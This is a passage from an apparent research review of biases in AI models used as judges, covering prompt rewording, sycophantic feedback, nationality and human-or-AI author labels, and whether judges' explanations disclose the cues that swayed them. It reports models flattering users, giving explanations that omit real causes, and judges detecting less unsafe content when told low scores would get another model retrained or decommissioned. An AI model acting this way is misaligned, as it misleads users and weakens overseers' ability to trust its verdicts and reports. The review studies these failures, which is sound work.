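| Factual accuracy of a statement | 250 | Yes or no | 5.7 points |
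| Which of two answers is better | 130 | A or B | 4.5 points |
| Which of two passages is more relevant | 250 | A or B | 3.4 points |

Bellibatlu and colleagues treat two points as the smallest loss that matters in practice, a threshold they set after seeing the first judge's results. Models from the same company tend to behave alike, and once the analysis allowed for this, the loss clearly exceeded the threshold only for coherence and factual accuracy.

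Coherence stands out partly because a five-point scale gives a verdict more ways to change. When the researchers merged scores of 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell from 18.1 to 7.4 points. The judges were also least accurate on coherence. The best judge matched the human score for 45.2% of summaries, while always answering 4 would have matched 34.8%. A good part of the instability may therefore come from summaries with no obvious score. A yes/no format, however, can hide a real change, because a judge that becomes less confident in a yes may still answer yes.

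#### Why noisy judges can look stable

Subtracting the baseline is necessary, but it can make a noisy judge look insensitive to wording. Suppose a judge answers yes to an item 90% of the time under one wording and 60% of the time under another. Two runs of the first wording agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²) and two runs of the second agree 52% of the time, for an average of 67%. A run of the first wording agrees with a run of the second 58% of the time (0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4). The measured loss is only 9 points, although the wording changed the chance of a yes by 30 points.

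For a yes/no question, the expected loss on an item is the square of the change in the judge's probability of answering yes. If a judge has no noise, that probability moves between 0% and 100% on each item it flips, which gives a loss of 1. A judge whose answers vary on the same item tends to show smaller changes, and squaring makes them smaller still.

The same thing happened with a real judge. When Claude Haiku 4.5 judged coherence through a direct connection, it agreed with itself on 99.8% of identical prompts, and rewording the prompt lowered agreement by 20.6 points. Bellibatlu and colleagues then ran it inside an agent harness, software that passes work to a model in batches. Agreement on identical prompts fell to 68.4%, and the measured drop from rewording shrank to 12.4 points even though the judge had become less reliable. They therefore leave out any result where a judge agrees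 with itself on fewer than 90% of identical prompts.

No person or model independently checked the assumption that the paired instructions mean the same thing, though most of the published wordings look interchangeable.

#### The reversed factuality question

An earlier version of *JudgeSense* reported a much larger effect on judgements of factual accuracy, with eight of nine judges changing about 37% of their verdicts. In most of its instructions, "yes" meant that the response was accurate, but one asked whether the response contained factual errors, so "yes" meant that it was inaccurate. The analysis compared the "yes" and "no" answers without adjusting for this difference, so it counted a judge that answered both questions correctly as having changed its verdict.

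Correcting for the reversed question removed every flip for those eight judges and lowered the flip rate of the ninth, Mistral 7B, from 28.6% to 11.8%. The similar results across judges were an early sign of the problem, since nine unrelated models were unlikely to share nearly the same weakness.

The researchers have since withdrawn those data. The current version has no reversed questions, so its 5.7-point loss has a different cause. The corrected figures also don't show that judges handle negation perfectly, because the researchers may have just left out the reversed question. Hwang and colleagues avoided the error by counting matching answers, rather than differing ones, as contradictions.

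### Feedback on work that the user likes or dislikes

In the classic experiment on opinions in the prompt, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked five AI assistants, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, for feedback on mathematics, arguments and poems. The user expressed no preference in the baseline prompt but did in the others. Their measure, feedback positivity, is the share of passages that receive more positive feedback than they did in the baseline. It should be close to 50% if preferences had no effect, since either piece of feedback would be equally likely to be the more positive one. The assistants consistently adjusted their feedback to suit the user's preference.

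*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) repeated the test on 100 poems with Starling-LM, an older open model. Feedback positivity was 70% when the user liked the poem and 7% when the user disliked it. Disliking the poem moved the figure about twice as far from 50% as liking it did.

These results are less clear-cut than contradictory answers to two opposite questions. Feedback positivity compares the tone of two reviews, which may still list the same faults. It also records only which review is more positive, so a slight change in warmth counts as much as a reversal. A user's dislike of a poem is also some evidence about the poem, at least about how one reader received it. The same shift in feedback is harder to defend for a mathematical solution, where the steps are either valid or not.

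More recently, *Challenging the Evaluator* (Kim and Khashabi, 2025) separated the user's involvement from the content of the opinion by comparing two ways of presenting a counterargument to a model's answer. Models accepted the counterargument more often when it arrived as the user's next message than when they judged both positions side by side. They were also more likely to give way when the user provided detailed reasoning, even if its conclusion was wrong, and casual objections persuaded them more than formal critiques. Because the same disagreement appears in both presentations, its content alone can't explain the difference. An evaluator settling a dispute should therefore see both positions together, with neither presented as the user's.

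*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) makes a similar comparison using posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. A model first evaluates a post attributed to an unspecified person, then receives the same text as a message from the user. The second prompt does not ask for an evaluation, so the task changes along with the author. A model might agree with the first-person version mainly because it treats the message as a request for support, rather than because it favours users.

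### Calling one speaker "Me"

Farzi, Dietz and Carton (2026), in *Sycophancy Negatively Affects LLM-as-a-Judge in Conflict Evaluation*, took arguments between Wikipedia editors that end in a personal attack and replaced one editor's username with "Me", leaving the messages unchanged. Four models then answered three questions about each conversation: whether it ended in an attack, who made the attack and whose behaviour was more problematic. In half of the tests, the researchers gave the models only the messages that led up to the attack.

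| Question | Final attack | All usernames shown | Attacker is "Me" | Another speaker is "Me" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whose behaviour was worse? (names the attacker) | Shown | 66.7% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
| | Hidden | 48.2% | 38.3% | 54.8% |
| Who made the attack? (correct) | Shown | 78.5% | 72.0% | 78.5% |
| | Hidden | 46.3% | 40.0% | 48.5% |
| Was there an attack? (yes) | Shown | 75.8% | 75.0% | 76.3% |
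| | Hidden | 29.7% | 29.9% | 29.4% |

The person who made the attack isn't necessarily the one who behaved worse overall, so the first question has no certain answer. The comparison is still valid because the conversation is the same in every column. Calling the attacker "Me" made the models 8.2 points less likely to name that person when the attack was visible and 9.9 points less likely when it wasn't. Among cases where a model had recognised a visible attack, the share that blamed the attacker still fell from 67.7% to 57.7%, so the drop didn't come from missing the attack.

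The averages hide large differences between models. With the attack visible, the share blaming the attacker fell by 19.6 points for Llama 3.1 8B and 18.2 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but by only 3.1 for Mistral 7B and 2.1 for GPT-4.1-mini. All four are small by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about the strongest judges.

Farzi and colleagues also report that 40.6% of judgements that initially blamed the attacker changed when the attacker became "Me" and the attack was hidden. This figure overstates the effect of the name, because the models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and the study did not measure how often answers change when the same prompt is rerun. When the models were asked whether there was an attack, with the attack hidden, 17.1% of the initial yes answers also changed, although the overall share of yes answers barely moved. The average shifts in the table are a better guide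 to that effect.

Calling a speaker other than the attacker "Me" seems to improve the judgements, but mostly through elimination. In a two-person conversation, a model that avoids naming "Me" can only choose the attacker. When models were asked who made a visible attack, the improvement was 13.1 points with two speakers and was gone by six.

Farzi and colleagues interpret the pattern as favouritism towards the narrator. A more mundane possibility is that the model avoided the answer option "Me" because, as a reply to "Who made a personal attack?", it could seem to refer to the model itself. That would produce the same pattern, including the lack of any effect on the yes/no question. A version that marked one speaker as the user but kept the username as the answer option would help to separate the two explanations.

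If the models do favour the narrator, whether this is a mistake depends on the evidence. A judge that can't see the attack might reasonably guess that the person reporting a dispute is more often its victim, but that guess should have almost no effect on the verdict when the attack is visible. In either case, a moderation system can avoid the problem by giving every speaker a neutral label before the judge sees the conversation.

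## Labels that name the author of a text

A moderation system can hide who is speaking, but a judge often receives essays, job applications and health advice with a description of the author, such as their nationality or whether they are a person or an AI.

### Nationality labels on political statements

Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, ran paired tests of such labels on four models that are now old: OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek Reasoner, xAI's Grok 2 and Mistral Large. Their study appeared as a preprint in May 2025 and in *Science Advances* that November. The figures here come from the preprint.

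First, each model wrote 50 short statements on each of 24 topics, such as mask rules, renewable energy and the war in Gaza. The models were prompted for the right position to hold on each topic. All four models then rated their agreement with each of the 4,800 statements, from 0 to 1, and gave a brief reason for each rating.

Each model rated every statement once under each of ten prompts, for a total of 192,000 ratings. One prompt named no author. The others attributed the statement to a person, to a person from China, France or the US, to an unspecified language model, or to one of the four models, named with its country.

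#### Agreement without a label

When no author was named, the average rating was above 90% for every combination of writer and rater. Germani and Spitale conclude that the models don't hold the sharply opposed national ideologies that press coverage often suggests. The evidence for this is fairly weak, because a model asked for the right position on a controversial topic tends to write something moderate that other models can accept. Statements by people with strong views might have divided the raters more.

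Taiwan's sovereignty was the main exception. DeepSeek gave its own statements on Taiwan an average of 91.7% and Grok 2's only 56.3%.

A starting rating of 95% leaves little room for an increase, so the study is much better at detecting labels that lower agreement than labels that raise it.

#### The fall under Chinese attribution

All four models agreed less with statements when the prompt attributed them to a person from China. Agreement fell most for DeepSeek, the only Chinese model, by an average of 6.2 percentage points across all topics. The falls were larger for the three topics on international relations: Taiwan, the war in Ukraine and the war in Gaza.

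| Rater | Change from no label to "a person from China", international topics |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek Reasoner | −24.4 points |
| Grok 2 | −14.2 points |
| Mistral Large | −4.5 points (not statistically significant) |
| o3-mini | −2.6 points |

These three topics made up an eighth of the statements but accounted for about half of DeepSeek's overall fall in agreement. Its agreement fell by 23.2 points on Ukraine and rose by 1.2 on Gaza, which implies a fall of about 51 points on Taiwan, from roughly 79% to 28%. The University of Zurich's *AI Evaluates Texts Without Bias*, a press release about the study, gives a reduction of "up to 75 percent" for Taiwan, which presumably describes some of the statements rather than the average.

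The label often mattered little on other subjects. Germani and Spitale saw no effect on the environmental topics. DeepSeek's agreement fell sharply on media freedom, but not significantly on health misinformation or the regulation of social media.

#### Where "95% to 15%" comes from

DeepSeek's agreement with a single statement supporting Ukraine fell from 95% to 15% when the stated author changed from "a person" to "a person from China". Germani and Spitale present this as an illustration, but other writing sometimes reports it as the study's result. DeepSeek's average fall on Ukraine was less than a third as large.

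In one of several such examples in the preprint, DeepSeek's rating of a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to 0% under the same change of label. In another, its rating fell from 50% to 0% when the prompt named DeepSeek as the author, but the two statements compared were only similar.

Each model rated each statement only once per label, so the study cannot measure how much ratings vary between reruns, and no single example can show how much of a change came from the label. The averages over hundreds of statements are much more reliable. The p-values deserve less weight because they treat every rating as independent. Fifty statements by one model on one topic are bound to resemble each other, so small effects can look more certain than they are.

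#### Prejudice or a different question

Germani and Spitale suggest that the models treat a person as likely to share their government's position and mark down a statement that doesn't fit it. They doubt that the models are simply biased against Chinese authors. DeepSeek's stated reasons support this explanation. It rejected the Taiwan statement on the grounds that a Chinese person should support the One-China principle, and the Ukraine statement because it departed from China's official neutrality.

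The pattern across topics is consistent with the judge's explanation, though such explanations don't always reveal what changed a verdict. The effect was largest for statements likely to contradict Chinese policy and absent for statements about the environment. A similar mismatch lowered agreement for an American author. Grok 2 rated its agreement with a statement in favour of publicly funded universal healthcare at 95% when the author was "a person" and 0% when the author was "a person from the USA", citing the conflict with the existing American system.

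If this explanation is right, the models rated how well the statement suited its supposed author, although the prompt called for a rating of how far they agreed with it. That is still an error, since an argument for universal healthcare is no worse because an American makes it. But clearer instructions might correct it more easily than they would correct a general bias against a nationality.

Statements defending Beijing's position would help to separate the two explanations. A Chinese label should lower agreement with these statements if the models are biased against Chinese authors, but not if they are checking whether a statement fits its named author. The four models probably wrote few such statements, so the existing data can't show which explanation is right.

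### Attribution to an AI

The same experiment gives only weak evidence that LLM judges are biased against text attributed to other models. Attributing a text to an unspecified language model, rather than giving no label, lowered agreement by 0.85 points for Mistral, 0.53 for DeepSeek and 0.34 for Grok 2, but raised it by 0.60 points for o3-mini.

Attributing the text to "a person" also slightly lowered agreement for the first three models and raised o3-mini's by 0.67 points, so part of the change came from naming any author. o3-mini's agreement differed by only 0.07 points between a human and an AI author. In the press release, Spitale says the results suggest "a built-in distrust of machine-generated content", which is strong wording for effects smaller than one point in a hundred.

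Still, an AI label might matter more when the judge has more reason to doubt the text. When the judge already agrees with a political statement, a label can do little to change the judgement.

### Human and AI labels on health advice

In *Label Effects*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested human and AI labels on answers to 150 health questions. Each question had one answer by a human professional and one by GPT-4o, and each answer appeared under both labels. This design separates the effect of the label from the effect of who wrote the text.

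Forty people, nearly all without a medical background, each read 12 answers and rated them from 1 to 5 on qualities such as credibility, objectivity and clarity. The trust score was the average of these ratings. Nobody saw the same answer under both labels.

| Real author | Labelled human | Labelled AI |
|---|---|---|
| Human professional | 3.67 | 3.56 |
| GPT-4o | 3.92 | 3.78 |

Participants trusted the answers an average of 0.13 points more when they were labelled as human. The actual author had a larger effect, with GPT-4o's answers scoring 0.23 points higher than the professionals'. GPT-4o's answers still scored higher when they were labelled as AI and the professionals' answers were labelled as human.

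Eight LLM judges, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2, then rated the answers on the same scale. All eight gave higher average scores under the human label, and most of the differences were statistically significant. The judges also preferred GPT-4o's answers regardless of label.

In a follow-up test on open models, Sun and colleagues added a meaningless placebo label, "[TAG]", as a baseline. Scores under the placebo were closer to those under the human label than to those under the AI label, so the AI label seems to have lowered trust more than the human label raised it. The placebo is not quite neutral, though, because a judge might find an unexplained tag odd.

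The wording of the human label is also unclear. Sun and colleagues describe it as "Human Authored" in one place and "Human Professionals" in another. If participants saw the second version, the label indicated expertise as well as human authorship, and expertise is a sensible reason to trust medical advice.

### What eye movements and attention weights can show

Sun and colleagues also looked for signs of how people and models used the labels. They recorded participants' fixations, the brief pauses the eyes make during reading. Participants fixated more on the label when it named a human author, and more on the answer when the label named an AI.

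People may have looked longer under the AI label because they were checking the answer more closely. But the experiment didn't plant errors in the answers, so it can't show whether they would have caught more errors under that label.

For six open models, Sun and colleagues measured attention weights instead. Language models process text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. When a model produces its score, each attention weight sets how much information it draws from one earlier token. The researchers added up the last layer's weights on the label and on the answer, and divided each total by the number of tokens in that part. They then took the logarithm of the ratio of the label's result to the answer's, which is positive when the label receives more attention per token.

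The ratio was positive for every model and larger for the human label than for the AI label. This doesn't show that the models relied mainly on the label. Suppose a label of 10 tokens receives 5% of the attention and an answer of 200 tokens receives 40%. The answer gets eight times as much attention in total, even though the label gets 2.5 times as much per token.

The placebo label is another reason not to treat attention as a measure of influence. It often received the most attention of the three labels, although it means nothing and produced scores close to those under the human label.

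Attention weights show where a model can draw information from at a particular step, but not what that information is or whether the score depends on it. The label came before the answer in the prompt, and these models process text from left to right, so by the last layer the positions that hold the answer may already carry information about the label. Weights from one layer also don't show what happened in earlier layers.

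Sun and colleagues accept that their measurements show correlation rather than causation, and suggest removing or moving the label's tokens to see whether attention and trust change together. The study's best causal evidence is that the score changed when the researchers changed the label but kept the answer the same.

#### Uncertainty about the score

Finally, Sun and colleagues measured the models' uncertainty. Before choosing a score, a model assigns a probability p to each of the five options. The entropy of these probabilities, −Σ p log p, is zero when one score has all the probability and reaches its maximum of about 1.61 when all five are equally likely. Entropy was higher under the AI label than under the human label, and entropy under the placebo was close to that under the human label.

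The higher entropy may not be a separate effect of the label, such as hesitation about AI-written advice, because a small drop in the score could also produce it. A model that always gives 4 has an entropy of zero. If a label moves a fifth of the probability from 4 to 3, the average falls to 3.8 and the entropy rises to 0.50.

### A judgement that depends less on the author

Trust is partly a judgement about the source, so a label might affect it more than other judgements. In *Label Over Logic?*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) asked people to judge logic instead. They used short comments on news articles, and half of the comments contained a fallacy, such as a slippery slope or an appeal to tradition. The 505 participants each rated the logical accuracy of 32 comments from 1 to 5. Each participant saw either one author label on every comment or no labels at all.

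| Label | People's average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| None | 2.40 |
| AI | 2.53 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |

Ratings of sound comments averaged 3.84 and hardly varied with the label. The human labels therefore made people worse at telling good arguments from bad ones, shrinking the gap in ratings from about 1.4 points to 0.5. People in the two groups shown human labels also finished about three minutes sooner on average. Ratings with the AI label were close to those with no label, so here the human label caused most of the difference between the AI and human labels.

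GPT-5.2, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated the same comments under the same labels. The labels had no significant effect on how well the models separated fallacious comments from sound ones. They had a small overall effect on the scores, but no two labels differed significantly after correction for multiple comparisons. The models' ratings were also stable across labels when the models were prompted to reason step by step or to act as an expert.

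The models ignored the label, but they separated sound comments from fallacious ones less sharply than people who saw no label. Those people rated sound comments about 1.4 points higher than fallacious ones, while the gap was 1.24 points for Gemini, 0.70 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for Claude.

*Label Effects* found a consistent shift and Nahar and colleagues didn't. The difference in the questions asked is a more likely reason than the choice of models alone, because both studies tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Asking a judge to rate trust invites it to consider who is speaking, while asking it to rate logic directs it to the argument. However, the subject matter also differed, and no experiment described so far in this report asks both questions about the same texts. The two results may also be closer than they look, since a small shift across many labels is hard to detect.

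### When authorship is fair evidence

Knowing who wrote a text is useful when the judge can't check the content. Suppose 80% of a medical expert's answers are accurate, compared with 60% of a stranger's. A judge with no other information should be 20 percentage points more confident in an answer from the expert.

The label should matter less once the judge has examined the answer. If the judge finds evidence that is ten times as likely in an accurate answer as in an inaccurate one, the probability of accuracy rises to about 98% for the expert's answer and 94% for the stranger's. A judge that keeps a 20-point gap between them, when 4 points would be reasonable, is giving the label too much weight, even though the label is informative.

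For some questions, changing the author label should not change the rating at all. Whether a conclusion follows from its premises doesn't depend on the author, and neither does the strength of the case for media freedom. People in the fallacy experiment had everything they needed to judge the arguments, so their higher ratings under the human labels are hard to defend. Treating the nationality labels in Germani and Spitale's study as evidence is equally hard to defend.

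The health labels are a less obvious case. In this experiment the judges scored GPT-4o's answers above the professionals', so by their own standard the AI label should have raised their expectations if it changed them at all. But that standard may be poor, because the scores covered clarity and readability as well as credibility, and LLM judges may favour text written by models. Some models also invent facts, so a reader might reasonably be wary of medical advice from an AI. Without an independent check of medical accuracy, the study shows that the label influenced the judges but not that it made their judgements less accurate.

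Names and institutions can also lead to counting the same evidence twice. If an admissions office already considers an applicant's school separately, and the judge raises the essay's mark because of the school, the school counts twice and the mark no longer measures the essay. Applicants can also object that it is unfair to lose marks for belonging to a group, even when the group's average is informative.

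A label must also be true to be useful. An author who benefits from the label "written by an expert" has a reason to add it even if it is false, so a system that relies on labels needs a way to verify them.

### Judging with and without the source

The University of Zurich press release recommends asking the model the same question twice, once with the source named and once without, or checking the result with a second model. A longer list from Germani and Spitale, published by the German science news service idw, adds a scoring rubric and human review.

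Asking for a verdict with and without the author label is a good way to audit a judge, provided that the developer runs each version several times to allow for rerun noise. The comparison doesn't show which verdict is better. If the author is irrelevant to the task, the developer can use the verdict without the label. If the author is relevant, it is safer to record a verdict on the text first and then decide separately how much the source should change it. Even without a label, a text can reveal its author's nationality or profession.

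Checking with a second model is less helpful, because two models with the same bias can agree and both be wrong. Germani and Spitale advise treating it as a warning sign if two models diverge once the source appears. But all four of their models lowered their ratings under the Chinese label, and all eight judges in *Label Effects* favoured the human label.

The suggested rubric scores evidence, logic, clarity and counter-arguments. It could help because these criteria have little to do with the author, which would fit the stable results on fallacies. But a list of criteria isn't enough on its own. The judges in *Label Effects* rated 13 qualities, including objectivity and clarity, and their average scores still changed with the label.

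Human reviewers have the same weakness if they see the label. In the fallacy experiment, people were far more susceptible to the label than the models were. A reviewer checking a judge for bias should therefore read the text before seeing the label or the judge's verdict.

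## Whether judges' explanations mention the cue

Most LLM judges can give a reason with each verdict. A developer can use these reasons to detect the influence of author labels only if a judge that relies on a label also mentions it.

### Labels swapped between two answers

In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) tested six judges on 100 pairs of answers from ELI5, a collection of plain-language explanations from Reddit, and 100 pairs of short stories from LitBench. They added one invented sentence about each text to the prompt. In the date test, they labelled one text as from 2025 and the other as from 1950, then swapped the labels and asked again. They did the same with labels for the author's age, gender, ethnicity and education, and for the source of the text, such as a human or a language model.

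The judge chose which text was better and briefly explained why. The cue acknowledgement rate is the share of these explanations that explicitly refer to the label, for instance by praising the newer answer as more current. The paper doesn't describe how the researchers identified such references.

On ELI5, swapping the dates shifted GPT-4o's choices by 30 percentage points in favour of the answer labelled 2025, and none of its explanations mentioned the date. Llama 3 70B shifted by 37 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash by 13, also without ever mentioning the date. Qwen3-235B mentioned it in 57% of its explanations and Gemma 3 27B in 46%, but their choices still shifted by 32 and 37 points.

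The table shows the results for stories. A positive shift favours the text labelled as recent, human or educated.

| Judge (LitBench) | Date: shift | Date: mentioned | Human or AI: shift | Human or AI: mentioned | Education: shift | Education: mentioned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 16 | 0% | 16 | 0% | 8 | 1.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 9 | 1% | 7 | 0% | 19 | 3% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 31 | 0% | 45 | 1.5% | 35 | 6.5% |
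| Qwen3-235B | 29 | 5% | 25 | 0% | 74 | 13% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 71 | 0% | 25 | 0% | 65 | 1.5% |
| Llama 3 70B | 14 | 0% | 11 | 0% | 46 | 5.5% |

Changing the date shifted Claude 3 Haiku's choices between stories by 71 points, but the model never mentioned the date. All six judges favoured the human label over the AI label, as did the judges of health advice.

The source labels had a smaller effect on ELI5, where GPT-4o, Gemini, Qwen and Llama shifted by 6 or 7 points and rarely or never mentioned the source. An expert label had more influence in an earlier workshop paper, *The Silent Judge* (Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah, 2025). GPT-4o chose the first answer 62% of the time when that answer was labelled as an expert's and the other as from an unknown source, and 44% of the time when the labels were reversed.

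Judges mentioned the education label most often. On ELI5, Qwen referred to it in 76% of explanations and Gemma in 58%, while the other four judges did so in 7% or fewer. Judges mentioned labels much less often for stories, perhaps because the author's education or the date is an obvious thing to cite when assessing factual accuracy but not when assessing a story.

The same difference affects whether the shifts are errors. A scientific explanation from 1950 may well be out of date, so a judge that can't check the facts has some reason to prefer a newer one. It seems to have less reason to prefer one story over another because of its date. All six judges are old by current standards, so the size of these shifts is weak evidence about the strongest judges available now.

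### What the shift measures

Marioriyad and colleagues define their verdict shift rate as a flip rate, but according to the captions, the numbers they report are the difference in how often the judge chose the first text under the two label orders. Some of the values are negative, which is impossible for a flip rate.

*The Silent Judge* gives the figures behind GPT-4o's 30-point shift. The model chose the first answer in 72 of 100 pairs when that answer was labelled 2025, and in 42 when it was labelled 1950, so at least 30 verdicts changed. But the totals would be the same if 86 verdicts had changed, with the model choosing the newer label in 58 pairs, the older label in 28, and the first answer regardless of label in the other 14.

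This matters most for the labels that seem to have no effect. Swapping gender labels produced shifts between −6 and +4 points, and Marioriyad and colleagues conclude that the judges are effectively insensitive to gender. The results suggest that no judge strongly favours one gender overall, but the label could still have changed many individual verdicts in both directions.

Rerun noise would be very unlikely to produce the 30-point shift, even if 86 verdicts had changed. The evidence for a 7-point shift is weaker and depends on how many verdicts changed. If only seven changed, all in the same direction, McNemar's test gives a p-value of about 0.016. If 14 changed one way and 7 the other, it gives 0.19.

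The published comparisons also have no neutral baseline, so they can't show whether the 2025 label helped an answer or the 1950 label hurt it.

### What a reader of explanations would miss

None of GPT-4o's 200 explanations from the ELI5 date test shows any sign that dates influenced the model. A developer can detect the effect by swapping the labels and counting the choices, without interpreting the explanations.

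Explanations can also make a cue seem more influential than it was. On ELI5, Qwen mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of explanations and Gemma in 25%, but the paired test found no consistent preference, with net shifts of −3 and 0 points.

The acknowledgement rate also has a weakness, because it covers all explanations, including those for verdicts that the label didn't affect. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked only at decisions that flipped. They tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admission decisions, and counted a factor as mentioned if the model used it to justify the decision or explicitly dismissed it, but not if the model merely repeated it from the application.

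One test varied a sentence about religion in 2,500 loan applications. Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, but cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where its decision flipped. For one pair of applications with identical finances, it treated the applicant's debts as an insurmountable problem in the first response and as outweighed by good credit in the second.

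Even this measure probably overstates how often the model left out a real cause. The published effect and p-value imply that roughly 350 decisions flipped, with only about 90 more in one direction than the other. Many of the flips could therefore be random variation between runs, and if religion didn't cause a flip, an explanation that doesn't mention it is accurate.

### Whether a short explanation should list every cause

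Leaving out the cue is defensible, because Marioriyad and colleagues asked the judges to explain briefly why the chosen response was better. That question is about the text's merits, so "it came from 2025" would be a poor answer, especially for a story. A judge can give sound reasons for its choice without listing everything that affected it. People do much the same, like the students who denied that a lecturer's manner had affected how they rated his looks.

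Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, make a broader version of this argument about chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before its answer. They argue that researchers too often call this reasoning unfaithful, meaning it misrepresents how the model reached its answer, when it is only incomplete.

Zaman and Srivastava gave three small models multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a Stanford professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, at least 80% of the models' reasoning texts did not mention it. The researchers then generated many texts for each question. For Gemma 3 4B, the chance that at least one of 16 texts mentioned the professor was close to 90%, while for the other two models it stayed below 50%. When the hint came from hidden metadata or visual markers, generating more texts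 hardly raised the chance of a mention for any of the three models.

The 90% figure offers little reassurance, because if each text had a 13% chance of mentioning the professor, at least one of 16 would do so about 89% of the time. A developer who reads one explanation per verdict would miss the hint in 87% of cases. The model that identified mentions was also unreliable, since only 36% of the texts it flagged mentioned the hint, and it found only 31% of the texts that did.

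A second experiment supports their argument better. Zaman and Srivastava gave a model a question with a hint, took reasoning it wrote that didn't mention the hint, and gave that reasoning back to the model with the original question and no hint. This raised the probability of the hinted answer. The reasoning therefore carried part of the hint's influence, perhaps by making a stronger case for that answer, and wasn't just a justification added afterwards.

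This finding doesn't directly apply to the explanations in Marioriyad and colleagues' study. Their output format put the choice before the reason, so the written reason can't have influenced the choice.

Giving a judge more room to reason doesn't guarantee that it will mention the cue either. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) told judges that low scores would lead to the retraining or decommissioning of the model under evaluation. They collected 18,240 verdicts from three judges on 1,520 responses. In the most affected case, the share of unsafe content that the judge detected fell by 9.8 percentage points, a relative drop of about 30%. The chain of thought never mentioned the warning.

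If a brief explanation isn't meant to list every cause, a judge that leaves out a cue isn't necessarily dishonest. But a developer then can't treat the omission as evidence that the cue had no effect, so judges' explanations aren't a good way to find bias.

### Labels on summaries of similar quality

In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) tested whether changing how judges explain their verdicts could make the verdicts more reliable. They used five small open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and 1,000 comparisons between summaries. In most tests, the same language model had written both summaries, so that they had the same meaning in different words. Two people checked 100 of the pairs, and one called 94 of them ties while the other called 92 ties.

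The labels attributed one summary to a language model and the other to an older program that selects sentences from the source. Tapwal and colleagues compared verdicts with no labels, with these labels, with the labels swapped, and with a placebo badge that gave no useful information. The table shows how often each judge chose summary 1 when prompted directly for a verdict and a short explanation.

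| Judge | No label | Original labels | Flipped labels | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 100% | 80% | 96% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 47% | 86% | 76% | 68% |
| Mistral 7B | 55% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 46% | 75% | 75% | 23% |
| Zephyr 7B | 51% | 100% | 100% | 92% |

Judges chose summary 1 more often under the original labels than with no label, which Tapwal and colleagues interpret as a preference for the language model label. Such a preference should have moved choices towards summary 2 when the labels were flipped, but every judge still chose summary 1 more often than with no label. Only Gemma and Llama responded to the flip at all. Most of the change must come from something other than the labels' content, such as a tendency to pick the first option when the prompt contains any label. The placebo results fit this explanation for four judges, though Qwen moved strongly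 the other way.

Another test has a similar problem. When Tapwal and colleagues showed judges flipped labels and then revealed the original ones, the judges changed 76% to 85% of their direct verdicts. Mistral changed 76%, even though it had chosen summary 1 every time when it saw each set of labels separately. The correction itself may have prompted the judges to reconsider, regardless of the new labels.

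### Asking for evidence before a preference

Tapwal and colleagues tried two other prompts. In one, they told the judge to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency before choosing. In the other, which they call Proof-Before-Preference, they told it to write notes on each of these qualities with supporting quotations, then score the summaries from those notes alone and derive its verdict from the scores.

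When given the list of criteria and no labels, the judges called 71% to 84% of pairs ties. Adding the original labels cut this to between 8% and 22%, and most choices went to summary 1. With the evidence-first prompt, the judges called 82% to 94% of pairs ties without labels and almost exactly as many with them. No label condition changed the share of choices for summary 1 by more than about one percentage point with this prompt.

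This is a large reduction. The many ties don't fully explain it, because the judges given only the criteria also started with many ties and then abandoned them. In the few pairs where the evidence-first judges did choose a winner, their choices also stayed close to evenly split.

Tapwal and colleagues don't report how well the evidence-first prompt identifies the better summary when there is a clear difference. Developers need to know this because a judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by labels and nearly always right on these summaries, but useless for choosing between a good summary and a bad one. The paper also gives no confidence intervals or repeat runs.

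The benefit was similar when the cue was in the summary itself. Padding one summary with redundant text, or making its tone more confident, moved 4% to 11% of direct verdicts towards it. The criteria prompt increased this to 8% to 14%, while the evidence-first prompt reduced it to 2% or less. A judge can mistake padding for detail or confidence for precision, so a list of qualities may give it more chances to reward padding and confidence.

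Evidence-first judging could be most useful for cues like length and tone, because a developer can't change these without rewriting the answer, but can hide an author label from the judge.

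## Confident and hesitant wording in the answer judged

Epistemic markers are phrases, such as "I am confident that" and "I'm not sure, but", that express how certain an answer's author is without changing the claim itself. Markers that express doubt are called hedges. In software, a comment that declares a program "correct code" is a similar cue.

### Hedges in answers that the judge could check

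Lee and colleagues (2024) ran the first systematic test of these markers in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, using a benchmark called EMBER. The first part of EMBER contains 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and Microsoft's New Bing gave to factual questions. Each answer comes with a reference answer and a human verdict on whether the chatbot was right.

GPT-4o then wrote two more versions of every answer, one with a confident marker and one with a hedge. It drew on the 20 markers of each kind that language models use most. The researchers checked the new versions and edited about 2% of them. Each judge saw the question, the reference answer and one version, and decided whether the answer was correct.

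The table shows how often five judges, all since replaced by newer models, accepted GPT-4's answers as correct. GPT-4 had answered 844 questions correctly and 156 incorrectly.

| Judge | Correct answers: no marker | Correct: confident | Correct: hedged | Incorrect answers: no marker | Incorrect: confident | Incorrect: hedged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
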